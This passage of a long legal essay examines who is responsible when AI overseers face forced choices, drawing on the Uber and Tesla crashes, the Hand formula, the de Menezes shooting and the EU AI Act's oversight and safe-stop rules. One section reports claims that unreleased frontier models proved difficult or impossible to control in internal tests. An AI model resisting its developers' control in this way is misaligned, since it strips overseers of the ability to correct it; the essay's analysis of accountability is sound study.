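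In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold the company accountable "in any way or form". This is too strong, since Uber settled with members of the victim's family within weeks, but nobody who designed the car or decided how to staff it was charged.

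Prosecuting the operator was defensible, but it is hard to justify treating her guilt as an answer to questions about Uber's responsibility. The pedestrian would probably have lived if the operator had been watching the road. She would probably also have lived if the car had warned the operator as soon as it detected a hazard it could not identify, or if a second employee had been on board.

### Benavides v. Tesla

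In a later case, an American jury divided responsibility between Tesla and a driver. In April 2019 the man was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

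In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Tesla asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside and said it would appeal.

The jury clearly did not think the driver's lapse had broken the chain of causation. It assigned him two thirds of the fault, but its punitive award left the company owing about $243 million. A share of the fault is therefore a poor guide to how severely a jury judges someone's conduct. However, a jury gives no reasons, and its verdict does not bind other courts. The driver was also a customer using his own car, not an employee assigned to monitor it.

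In both crashes, someone could have prevented the harm by looking at the road, yet juries and investigators still found the companies partly responsible. The companies would have a weaker defence if the overseer had been alert and had no safe option. Some legislatures have gone further and passed statutes that give immunity to people in the driving seat of certain automated cars.

### A conflict between explaining and blaming

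Chiodo and colleagues argue that designers face a trade-off between making a system easy to explain and making it clear who is responsible. They compare arrangements by how much the human contributes. For example, a route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout about when to leave, where to stop and what to avoid.

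A system that consults its user often is easier to understand, because each exchange reveals something about how the system is reaching its answer. But when such a system fails, it is harder to tell which of the many human and machine contributions led to the failure. If the human only accepts or rejects a finished plan, her contribution is obvious, but the reasoning behind the plan stays hidden. The paper calls this trade-off "unavoidable".

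The difficulty is real, but a single approval makes responsibility look somewhat clearer than it is. It makes it easy to establish who pressed the button, but not who deserves the blame, and it makes the mistake that Elish describes more likely. The argument is also mainly about separating the human's influence from the machine's. However often the agent consulted its operator, investigators can still look at budgets and emails to find out why there was no manual desk.

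When the designer's and the overseer's contributions to a harm cannot be separated, Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for that disease so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one of the employers. The comparison with AI is also loose, because asbestos exposure can be measured in years, but no common unit exists for measuring a designer's confusing screen against an overseer's hasty approval.

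### What the overseer still owes

An overseer left with only harmful options still has to choose the least harmful one she can identify. If she knowingly picks a worse one, she is responsible for the additional harm, regardless of who closed the desk. But with 40 seconds and a poor screen, she only has to make a reasonable attempt, even if she chooses wrongly, as Taney said of the passenger.

The overseer also has a duty to keep safe options available by, for example, watching the road or learning the emergency procedure. The Tempe operator failed to do this. An employer can make this duty almost impossible to fulfil, for instance by requiring a person to watch an uneventful screen for ten hours.

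Before and after an emergency, the overseer's most useful duty is to report what is wrong. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, propose that the law recognise partial responsibilities, including a duty to signal a problem without a duty to solve it. This suits overseers such as the operator, who cannot reopen the desk but may be the first to notice that nobody can stop the agent safely. Once she reports the danger, managers who had overlooked it know about it, and if they carry on they are closer to recklessness than to negligence.

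Whether she should refuse the post altogether is less clear. One could say, as Donagan did of people who make conflicting promises, that someone who agrees to oversee a system she knows she cannot control is at fault from the start. Her consent may even allow the system to run, if the rules require a human overseer and she agrees to be one in name only. But she may need the wages, her replacement may be less careful, and walking out mid-shift could be worse than staying.

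A duty to refuse the job seems fair only if the overseer understands how serious the danger is, has reported it without result, and has reason to think the company could not run the system without someone in her role. Few overseers will know that much. Even if one did and took the job anyway, the company would still be responsible to its customers, who never agreed to the risk.

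## When developers and deployers are at fault

A forced choice does not prove that anyone designed the system badly, because bad luck can destroy options that careful people had kept open. A developer or deployer is at fault when four conditions hold together:

1. It foresaw the forced choice when it fixed the design, or should have.
2. A better design was feasible at reasonable cost.
3. It controlled the feature that closed the option.
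4. It failed to act.

This list combines ordinary negligence law with what the European Court of Human Rights expected of planners, though no known court uses it. Dropping any of the conditions would mean blaming some people unfairly.

### Foresight, control and failure to act

The foresight condition protects designers from being judged in hindsight, which worried the dissenters in *McCann*. The electricity company only had to foresee that an operator would eventually need to stop the agent in a hurry, not that an overload would occur on that particular evening. Published guidance makes that need hard to deny. In December 2025, the American agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which warns owners of critical infrastructure about AI models that drift over time and about bypasses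 of safety processes. The guidance also stresses failsafe mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

Software rarely has a clear point at which its design becomes fixed. A developer may update an agent every month, and each update is a chance to reconsider what happens when someone stops it. Both businesses also learn from near misses and failed drills. A company that was blameless when it closed the desk may therefore be at fault a year later for leaving it closed.

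The condition about control is needed because blaming a company for something it could not change would be as unfair as blaming the operator for the missing desk. But control includes the power to refuse, so a developer that cannot staff its customer's control room is still responsible for choosing whether to sell the agent to a customer that has no fallback.

A company can also deal with the worst of the danger without choosing the best design. If it closes the desk but pays for reliable batteries at the hospital, the operator can approve the agent's plan without endangering patients, though she may still dislike her options.

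### Weighing the cost of a precaution

American lawyers often use a 1944 accident in New York harbour to think about reasonable cost. That January, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier after men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence.

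Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He wrote P for the probability of an accident, L for the size of the loss and B for the burden of the precaution. An owner who leaves out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Hand thought it fair to require an attendant on the barge during daylight working hours, because the harbour was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges. He blamed the owner for the attendant's absence only in relation to the sinking. An attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored him. A company should likewise be at fault only for the harm that the missing option would have prevented.

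When a precaution removes only part of a risk, its cost should be compared with the harm it prevents. The desk prevents 0.19 casualties a year on the invented figures used earlier. Suppose that preventing one casualty is worth $3 million, and that the company could instead install a remote switch at the substation most likely to cause trouble.

| Precaution | Casualties avoided a year | Value a year | Cost a year |
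|---|---|---|---|
| Manual desk | 0.19 | $570,000 | $300,000 |
| Remote switch | 0.15 | $450,000 | $100,000 |

Either precaution is worth its cost, so a company that provides neither is negligent. Once the company has the switch, replacing it with the desk would prevent only another 0.04 casualties a year, a benefit worth $120,000, but would cost an extra $200,000. The company could therefore close the desk and rely on the switch without being negligent, even though the desk is safer.

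Hand put no numbers into the formula. The result depends heavily on P, which the company has to estimate and has a financial reason to underestimate. The formula also counts a dollar saved by the company as equal to a dollar of harm to its customers, who may get none of the saving. That is a good reason to favour safety when the two sides are close.

The burden of a precaution includes its effect on the people who carry it out. Hand wrote that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", since the attendant has to go ashore sometimes. An electricity company should not avoid paying for a fallback by making one operator watch the agent through a double shift.

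### What a careful designer could have done

A company that never looked for a better design has little basis for claiming that none was feasible. Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for oversight that can guide the search, three for monitoring a system and two for intervening. To monitor the system, the overseer must receive the right information and be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must have the necessary authority and skill, and the intervention must be viable in the circumstances.

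Going through this list before closing the desk would have taken the company's managers perhaps an afternoon. They would have found an operator with the training and authority to stop the agent, but no viable way to use that authority, because stopping the agent would black out 60,000 homes.

Gaube and colleagues turned the list into a template for documenting who oversees what, and with which tools. They tried it on four uses of AI. In hiring, it showed that two people shared oversight and that each might leave a problem to the other. In automated insulin delivery, it recorded that patients can return to manual control at any time.

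Their account of air traffic control is the most relevant to the network, because aircraft cannot pause in flight while someone fixes the software. Controllers can switch off a faulty AI function and return to manual procedures. Many organisations also keep a basic backup system that does just enough to land every aircraft safely. Software changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without incident before controllers use them.

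Research team members with expertise in each field wrote these accounts, and they did not test whether filling in the template prevents accidents. Aviation is also more heavily regulated than most industries, so its precautions may be too expensive elsewhere. Still, the aviation example makes it hard for an electricity company to argue that a fallback is impractical for a system that cannot safely stop.

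### Degrees of fault

How much blame a company deserves depends mainly on what its managers wanted and knew, even though the same operator faces the same two buttons in each of these variants.

| Degree | Variant of the network example |
|---|---|
| Intent | During a dispute over prices, managers disable the desk so that the next fault will cause a blackout and put pressure on the regulator |
| Recklessness | A drill shows that nobody can stop the agent safely without the desk, and managers close it anyway |
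| Negligence | Managers see that staff seldom use the desk and never ask what it is for in an emergency |
| None | The company replaces the desk with a switch that passes every test, but a hidden manufacturing defect makes it fail |

If a company intends the harm, there is no need to weigh how burdensome a precaution would have been, since the company could have left the desk alone. Recklessness does require that weighing, because a company is reckless only if it had no good reason to take the risk. Every electricity company knows that its equipment will probably injure somebody one day, but that does not make supplying power reckless.

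The line between recklessness and negligence gives managers an incentive not to find out about risks. A manager who suspects that a drill would go badly can cancel it and later say he never knew. Courts often treat people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they had known it, and they should do so here. Otherwise a company that tested its system honestly would look worse than one that avoided testing because it feared the results.

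### A human kept to absorb the blame

Suppose the electricity company knows that 40 seconds is too short for anyone to judge the agent's plans, but keeps the approval button so that investigators will find an operator's name beside the decision after an accident. The company has then deliberately built one of Elish's moral crumple zones, which can also arise without anyone planning them.

A company that keeps a human operator to take the blame for a blackout neither intends nor wants the blackout. But it needs someone to blame only if it expects that something may go wrong, so its reason for keeping her is strong evidence that it foresaw the danger. If it could have made the system safer at reasonable cost, it is reckless. It also wrongs the operator, whose reputation it is prepared to sacrifice, and misleads anyone who takes her presence as a sign that the system is under control. Gaube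 and colleagues warn that human oversight can make the overseer a scapegoat and create an illusion of control.

Proving such a motive is hard, since few managers would write it down. A company may also have a decent reason alongside the bad one, such as a regulator's insistence on human approval. Its spending is a useful clue. If it pays for software that records every approval in detail but not for a longer warning or a second operator, it probably cares more about having a record of the operator's decision than about helping her make a good one.

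### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

If responsibility follows control, it will usually divide like this:

| Usually the developer's responsibility | Usually the deployer's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Interface, including how it displays uncertainty | Staffing and length of shifts |
| Alerts and how early they come | Workload and targets |
| Stop function and the state it leaves the system in | Training and practice |
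| Honest account of known failures | Fallback equipment and procedures |

The division of responsibility changes when control changes. If the electricity company turns down the alarm's volume, it becomes responsible for any alarm that operators fail to hear as a result. If the agent sends 300 approval requests an hour because the developer never taught it to combine them, the developer is partly responsible for the workload, no matter how many people the customer employs.

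A developer or deployer that knows about the other's failure can also share responsibility for it. A developer whose engineers visit the control room and see that the desk is gone can no longer assume that its customer has a fallback. It should at least warn the customer, and if the danger is serious enough, it should stop supplying the agent. A deployer that discovers a fault in the stop function and keeps using the agent shares the blame with whoever wrote the code.

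Courts can divide a loss among parties who contributed to it in quite different ways. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking because the barge's attendant was missing, and the two companies involved in the tug's work bore a third each. Equal shares are a crude way to divide a loss, but they are better than looking for a single culprit.

### Warnings to check everything

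A developer may try to shift its share of the responsibility to users by warning them. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, describes a chatbot promoted by the police technology company Axon that answers officers' questions about their department's rules. Axon promises "instant answers" but also tells officers always to verify them against the official policy. Officers who do so still have to look up the rule, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save them.

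A warning should reduce the developer's responsibility only if users can follow it and still use the product for its advertised purpose. An officer who reads "This tool does not include rule changes from the past month" knows when to look elsewhere. But "Check everything" defeats the product's purpose when checking takes as long as doing the job by hand. In the control room, a manual might tell operators to verify each of the agent's plans before approving it. If verification takes three minutes and operators have 40 seconds to respond to the alarm, the instruction doesn't protect anyone. It may even count against the developer, because it shows that the developer knew the plans could be wrong.

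The ACLU compares these products with the American B-17 bomber of the Second World War. By its account, more than 400 of the planes were lost in nearly identical crash landings, which the authorities blamed on the pilots. A psychologist then found that the levers for the wheels and the wing flaps were close together and looked the same, so exhausted pilots pulled the wrong one. Giving the levers differently shaped handles almost ended the problem. A warning to take care would have achieved little, because the pilots already knew which lever was which.

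Besides notices, Axon has tried a safeguard in its tool for drafting police reports from body-camera recordings. The tool can insert nonsense that an officer has to find and remove. The ACLU, which campaigns against AI-written police reports, doubts that this works and writes that police forces often leave such safeguards off. It gives no figures on how often officers skip checking the drafts, but its expectation that many will fits the results of the approval experiments.

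None of this excuses an officer who signs a false report without reading it, as the ACLU accepts. He had the safe option of reading it. The employer's share of the responsibility depends largely on the pace it sets. If a police department shortens the time for paperwork because the software is fast, it takes away the time officers need to follow the warning.

### The shooting of Jean Charles de Menezes

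An organisation can behave badly as a whole even when nobody in it has done anything bad enough to deserve punishment. That was roughly the outcome after London's Metropolitan Police killed an innocent man on 22 July 2005. *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2016) gives a full account.

Two weeks earlier, suicide bombers had killed 52 people on London's transport network. On 21 July other attackers attempted the same, but their bombs failed. Police traced one suspect, Hussain Osman, to a block of flats. Commander John McDowall planned to have surveillance officers watch the building and a specialist firearms team help stop people who came out. Surveillance was in place by about six in the morning, but nobody called the firearms team early enough, and it did not set out until after 9.30. Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian who lived in another flat behind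 the same front door, left for work at 9.33.

Officers followed him onto a bus and tried to work out who he was. He was described as a good likeness of Osman and, a few minutes later, as "not identical". The control room still came to believe the team had identified Osman. At Stockwell underground station the surveillance officers offered to stop him. Commander Cressida Dick, who was in charge by then, agreed but changed her mind when she heard the firearms team had arrived. She told that team to stop him, meaning that they should detain him. A briefing that morning had described the bombers as "deadly and determined", and the officers believed they were chasing one. They ran onto the train, and two of them shot him several times in the head.

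Prosecutors charged no individual because they could not disprove that the two officers honestly believed they were facing a bomber. Prosecutors thought Dick's planning had fallen below the standard of a reasonable officer, but was far from the gross negligence needed for manslaughter. They would also have had to prove that crime against a particular person, and a court cannot combine several people's failings to reach the threshold.

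They could, however, prosecute the police force as an employer under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The prosecution alleged 19 failings, many of them failures to pass on information, such as McDowall's plan not reaching the officers who had to carry it out and the surveillance team's doubts not reaching the control room. In November 2007 a jury convicted the force, which was fined £175,000 and ordered to pay £385,000 in costs. The jurors added that Dick bore no "personal culpability".

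De Menezes's cousin complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the failure to prosecute any individual breached the state's duty to investigate the death properly. The court disagreed, by 13 votes to four according to European Sources Online (2016). It accepted that people sometimes die because of failures in an overall system, even when no individual's error deserves criminal or disciplinary punishment. The complaint did not concern the planning, so the ruling does not show that the operation met the planning duty.

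Convicting the force was sensible, because getting information from the officers who have it to those who must act on it is an organisation's job, and no single officer could have done it alone. The force afterwards changed its command structure, control room and communications, which punishing one commander would not have achieved. But a fine on a public body penalises no senior officer personally, and if organisational fault always replaced individual fault, managers could use it to avoid blame.

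The electricity company could fail in the same way. An engineer knows that the agent cannot stop safely without the desk, a property manager knows that the desk will soon be removed, and a trainer knows that operators no longer practise emergencies. If nobody brings these facts together, each of the three may have done a reasonable job while the company has been negligent. That evidence would not make the company reckless, because it does not know of the risk until someone responsible connects the facts.

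### The excuse of competition

Companies often say that they could not afford a precaution because their rivals did without it. Hand's ruling in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic answer. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. A government station broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had sheltered behind a breakwater after at least some of their captains received the forecast. The two tugs carried on because their radios did not work. The radios belonged to the captains, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor inspected them.

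Only one shipping line routinely fitted its tugs with radios, so the owner could argue that it had followed normal practice. Hand replied that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts decide what care requires. A reliable radio was cheap and could save the barges under tow. The ruling also fits AI oversight because the owner had left its crews to provide their own safety equipment, much as some employers leave staff to work out how to check an AI system.

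Competition can make a precaution more expensive for one company than it is for society. Suppose a developer adds a safe stopping mode to its agent, raises the agent's price and loses a customer to a rival. The cost of building the mode counts toward B, the burden of precaution, but the lost sale mostly does not, because the rival gains what the developer loses.

A developer may sometimes be right that its caution protects nobody, because the customer will use a more dangerous agent instead. But any developer can say this about any other, and if they all accept it, none of them will build the safe version. Because the developer is judging its own case, it will also be tempted to overestimate how careless its rivals are. The argument is best used to persuade a government to impose the same rule on everyone. A company that has pressed for such a rule, and has meanwhile taken the precautions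 it could afford, deserves less blame than one that copied its competitors. The electricity company can hardly use this excuse, since local power networks seldom have competitors.

### Dilemmas that AI companies make for themselves

A company may also say that every option it now has is dangerous. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that researchers had not found a technical solution. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

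One option under debate is to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and her article attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models. If releasing the models and using them privately are both dangerous, an executive might feel as trapped as the operator in the control room.

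The executive's position is less like the operator's than it looks. The operator cannot wait, but a company can usually leave a model switched off while it works on the problem, though this costs money and delays any good the model might do. The company might add that a less careful rival would overtake it, which is the excuse of competition again. So the executive probably faces a hard choice, but whether that choice is forced depends on disputed predictions about what other companies would do.

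Even if the company's choice is forced, the company created the dilemma by training the model, as people create their own dilemmas in Donagan's example of conflicting promises. If switching the model off would be worse than using it under guard, the company may be right to use it now, but it may still have been wrong to train the model before knowing how to control it.

The companies clearly controlled that earlier decision and could have waited. There is also little doubt that they could foresee the risk, since, as Mills notes, AI leaders have long predicted systems that surpass human intellect. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The companies could reply that nobody knew this model would be so hard to control until they had trained and tested it. That defence is reasonable for the first such model, but much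 less so for the next one.

Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the companies failed to act. Some employees told Mills anonymously that they fear executives will put profit before safety. OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Delaying training is more relevant because it happens before the dilemma exists, while a company that slows its releases still has a dangerous model inside it. But the companies gave a reporter only brief statements, and the employees' fears are anonymous. To judge fault, an investigator would need to know the test results, which managers saw them, and what the company did before it began training the next model.

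## What current law requires of developers and deployers

Most current law on human oversight covers the overseer and her powers over the machine. Much less of it requires anyone to make sure she has a safe option, and the clearest example of such a requirement concerns cars.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. One way a system can qualify is through a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the electricity category narrowly, covering only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the network and are used by a company that its government has identified as critical.

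The agent in the control room would probably qualify as high-risk, since it acts to contain overloads, though the draft's examples support either classification. The draft treats software that detects anomalies to support decisions about power loads or shutdowns as high-risk, but not software that warns the control centre of a coming outage, because the warning is one precaution among several and the network can run safely without it.

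The draft also tells developers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A developer whose customers all have manual desks can therefore argue more easily that its agent is not high-risk, which rewards keeping a fallback. But the developer classifies the agent before selling it, and a customer may close its desk years later. That customer could then have neither the desk nor the protection of the oversight rules.

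Under the Act, a customer takes on the developer's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the developer specified, so a customer might make such a change by closing a desk that the manual's instructions depend on.

Under the draft's section on human involvement, having a human involved has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III, even if that person can overturn every output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes the draft less strictly, as saying that a system stays high-risk if the person placed beside it cannot in fact overturn its output. A developer may claim an exemption for a system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, and the human's role can help show that the work is of this kind. But the developer cannot qualify a system for the exemption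 "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

### What developers must build

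Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text as reproduced by the European Commission, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output.

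Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Bauer cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using an AI system.

An operator could have every ability on this list and still face a forced choice. She can override the agent's plan, but the article does not require the override to be harmless. It also sets no minimum warning time, so its wording allows a system to give her only 40 seconds' warning, unless one argues that nobody can oversee a network "effectively" in that time.

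The stop-button requirement is more promising, because the article requires a procedure that lets the system halt "in a safe state". On a narrow reading, this covers only the state of the software. The agent must finish or cancel what it was doing and not leave a switch half-operated, but the requirement does not cover what then happens to the town. On a wider reading, the state must also be safe for the people who depend on the network, so an agent that cannot stop without blacking out 60,000 homes does not comply.

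The wider reading fits the Act better. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a button that causes a dangerous blackout hardly does that. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, supports the same reading. The recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene" so as to avoid negative consequences, so the drafters evidently knew that intervening can itself do damage.

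A developer could reply that other parts of the Act treat a fallback as optional. Under Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, developers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. Article 14 also requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and it requires built-in measures only where they are technically feasible. The two articles are compatible if Article 14 sets the result and Article 15 leaves the method open. On that reading, the developer would need to provide a way to stop the agent safely, such as a simple program that holds the network steady while people take over, but would not have to supply a manual desk.

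How much it must spend on this is uncertain. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* uses the "reasonably practicable" standard from safety regulation to work out how far controls such as human oversight should go. In British workplace law, that standard requires an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula, which lets a company omit a precaution that costs even slightly more than the harm it prevents. On the invented figures used earlier, either test would require the manual desk.

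### What deployers must provide

Article 26 covers deployers. Their main oversight duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence, training and authority all describe the person, so the company could satisfy those three requirements on the day it closed the desk. "Support" is vaguer and might include a second operator or a manual procedure, but a court would have to interpret the word broadly.

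The article's first paragraph may help the operator more. It requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions for use, and Article 14 requires the developer to identify any oversight measures that deployers should put in place. If the instructions for the agent call for a manual desk, the electricity company has to keep one. The company is free to organise its staff and resources, but only to carry out those measures. The Act can therefore require a harmless option if the developer has written one into the instructions.

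A manual that sets strict requirements protects the developer if a customer ignores them, but it also makes the agent more expensive to run and harder to sell. If the manual doesn't mention a fallback, an inspector would have to argue that the developer broke Article 14 of the EU AI Act by leaving it out.

Deployers must also suspend a system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious enough risk, and must tell the developer and the authorities. But if the agent is the only thing balancing the network, the company cannot suspend it without causing the blackout itself. To be able to comply, the company needs a fallback, which the article does not mention.

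None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for the uses in Annex III start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but by October 2026 the only one published was on quality management, and no official standard yet defines a safe state.

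The rules will not cover some systems even after those dates. The European Commission notes that systems put into service before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A developer that keeps updating its agent may well bring it under the rules, but closing a desk would not, because it does not change the agent's design.

### Compensation under European product law

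The AI Act provides for inspections and fines, but it does not set out how an injured person can claim compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but, according to Bauer, withdrew it in February 2025. That leaves each country's own negligence law and the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product.

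Under the directive, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes, whether or not it was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, its instructions, and how it works with connected products. If an agent is safe only beside a manual desk, and its developer should have expected customers to close their desks, the developer could not easily defend it. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival agent with a safer stopping mode would not by itself prove a defect.

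Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The second test connects the directive to the human oversight rules in Article 14 of the AI Act. If a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective. Once the oversight rules apply in December 2027, who pays for a blackout could therefore depend on what "safe state" means in Article 14. Until then, victims will have to rely on the first test.

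Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes a victim by arguing that the operator took the harmful action. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer must pay the victim in full and can then try to recover a share from the third party. Only the victim's own fault can reduce the award. The manufacturer of a defective car would therefore owe victims all their losses, not just a share as in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

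This is an improvement for overseers, because blaming them does not help a developer defend against the victim's claim. But the directive largely does not cover the electricity company that closed the desk, since a business that only uses a product is not its manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the product. If a court decided that the agent was safe enough and that the closure was at fault, the victim would have to sue the company for negligence under national law. The directive also covers only death, injury and damage to private property or data, so a shop that lost a day's trade would get nothing from it.

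Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by the same date, 9 December 2026. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person there may have to wait for parliament to act or rely on the older national rules.

### Negligence and product law in the United States

In the United States, the main remedy is an ordinary negligence claim under state law. The Hand formula helps decide whether a company was careless, but a victim must first show that the company owed them a duty of care. A tenant who fell on his building's dark basement stairs during the 1977 New York blackout sued the electricity company, Consolidated Edison. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), the state's highest court held that the company owed him no duty because his landlord held the contract for power in the shared areas.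 Another court had already found the company grossly negligent. An American power company might therefore avoid paying many of the people it hurts, however badly it had treated its operator.

In a 2026 commentary, *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* Digest), Htin argues that the formula fails when courts apply it to oversight. The burden, B, is meant to be the effort of checking the AI system. But a hospital may buy a diagnostic tool because it detects patterns that no doctor can see. Checking its output is then impossible, so B is effectively infinite and the formula seems to show that nobody was negligent.

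This overstates the difficulty, because the formula can be applied to precautions other than an impossible check. The hospital could have ordered a second kind of test before surgery, or used the tool only to choose patients for a closer look. The useful part of Htin's argument is its conclusion that courts should stop measuring the overseer's effort and examine what developers and deployers did beforehand. Htin proposes three duties.

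Deployers would have to design the human's job around what people can do. A deployer would be negligent if it placed a person beside a system without following an established method for integrating the two. Overseers would need to see when the system is outside the conditions it was trained for and to practise handling its failures. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not notice the engines' uneven thrust for several minutes.

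Developers would have to show that their system was robust and that people could oversee it. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer proved it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Htin compares this with the European directive's presumption of causation, which is narrower because a victim who faces excessive technical difficulty must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

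Developers and deployers would share the third duty, to keep monitoring systems in use and report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once a danger had appeared there often enough, it would be foreseeable to everyone, and ignorance would no longer be a defence. The reports would also make it easier to estimate the probability of an accident, the hardest number in the formula.

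The proposal would do a lot for an overseer whose safe option is hidden, but less for one who has no safe option, because a clearer screen would not create one. Drills might still help her indirectly by showing managers that nobody can stop the agent safely. The weakest part is the protection for developers who follow a standard, because a developer could complete every document in the NIST framework and still sell an agent that cannot be stopped safely. Following industry practice does not prove that a company took enough care, as the case of the tugboat owner without radios showed.

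American product law comes closer to requiring a harmless option. Many state courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of tort law by the American Law Institute. Under it, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. A victim of the blackout could propose, as the alternative, an agent that hands the network to a simple backup program when someone stops it. Under the *Restatement*, a warning also does not substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted, so a manual telling operators to verify every plan would not excuse the lack of one.

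The law is less settled on whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over alleged defects in its app. That was an early ruling by one trial judge, and a court might treat custom software for a power company as a service.

Statutes add little so far. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects companies that follow NIST's framework, and Htin presents it as a working example of a safe harbour. But the protection covers only penalties under that Act, which only the state's attorney general can seek, and does not settle whether a company was negligent towards someone it injured. Htin also cites a Californian bill, SB 833, that would require real-time monitoring and human approval before an AI system acts in critical infrastructure. The approval requirement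 would not help the operator in the example, who already has an approval button.

### Contractual penalties for failed oversight

Bauer argues that until the European rules start, contracts will have to establish whether a company's human fallback is real. His paper models penalties that a firm promises its clients, not fines on individual overseers. The firm sells work produced with AI and says that skilled people can take over if the AI fails. The client cannot check this in advance, because the people's skill makes no visible difference until a failure. The firm can prove its claim by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, because a firm without a real fallback could not afford that promise.

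The sum has to exceed the client's loss, because some failures are impossible to prove:

promised payment ≥ value of the work ÷ chance of proving a failure

If the work is worth $100,000 and the client could prove only half of all failures, the firm must promise $200,000. The chance of proof falls further when the person checking the work relies on the same underlying AI model that produced it, since the checker may then make the same mistake.

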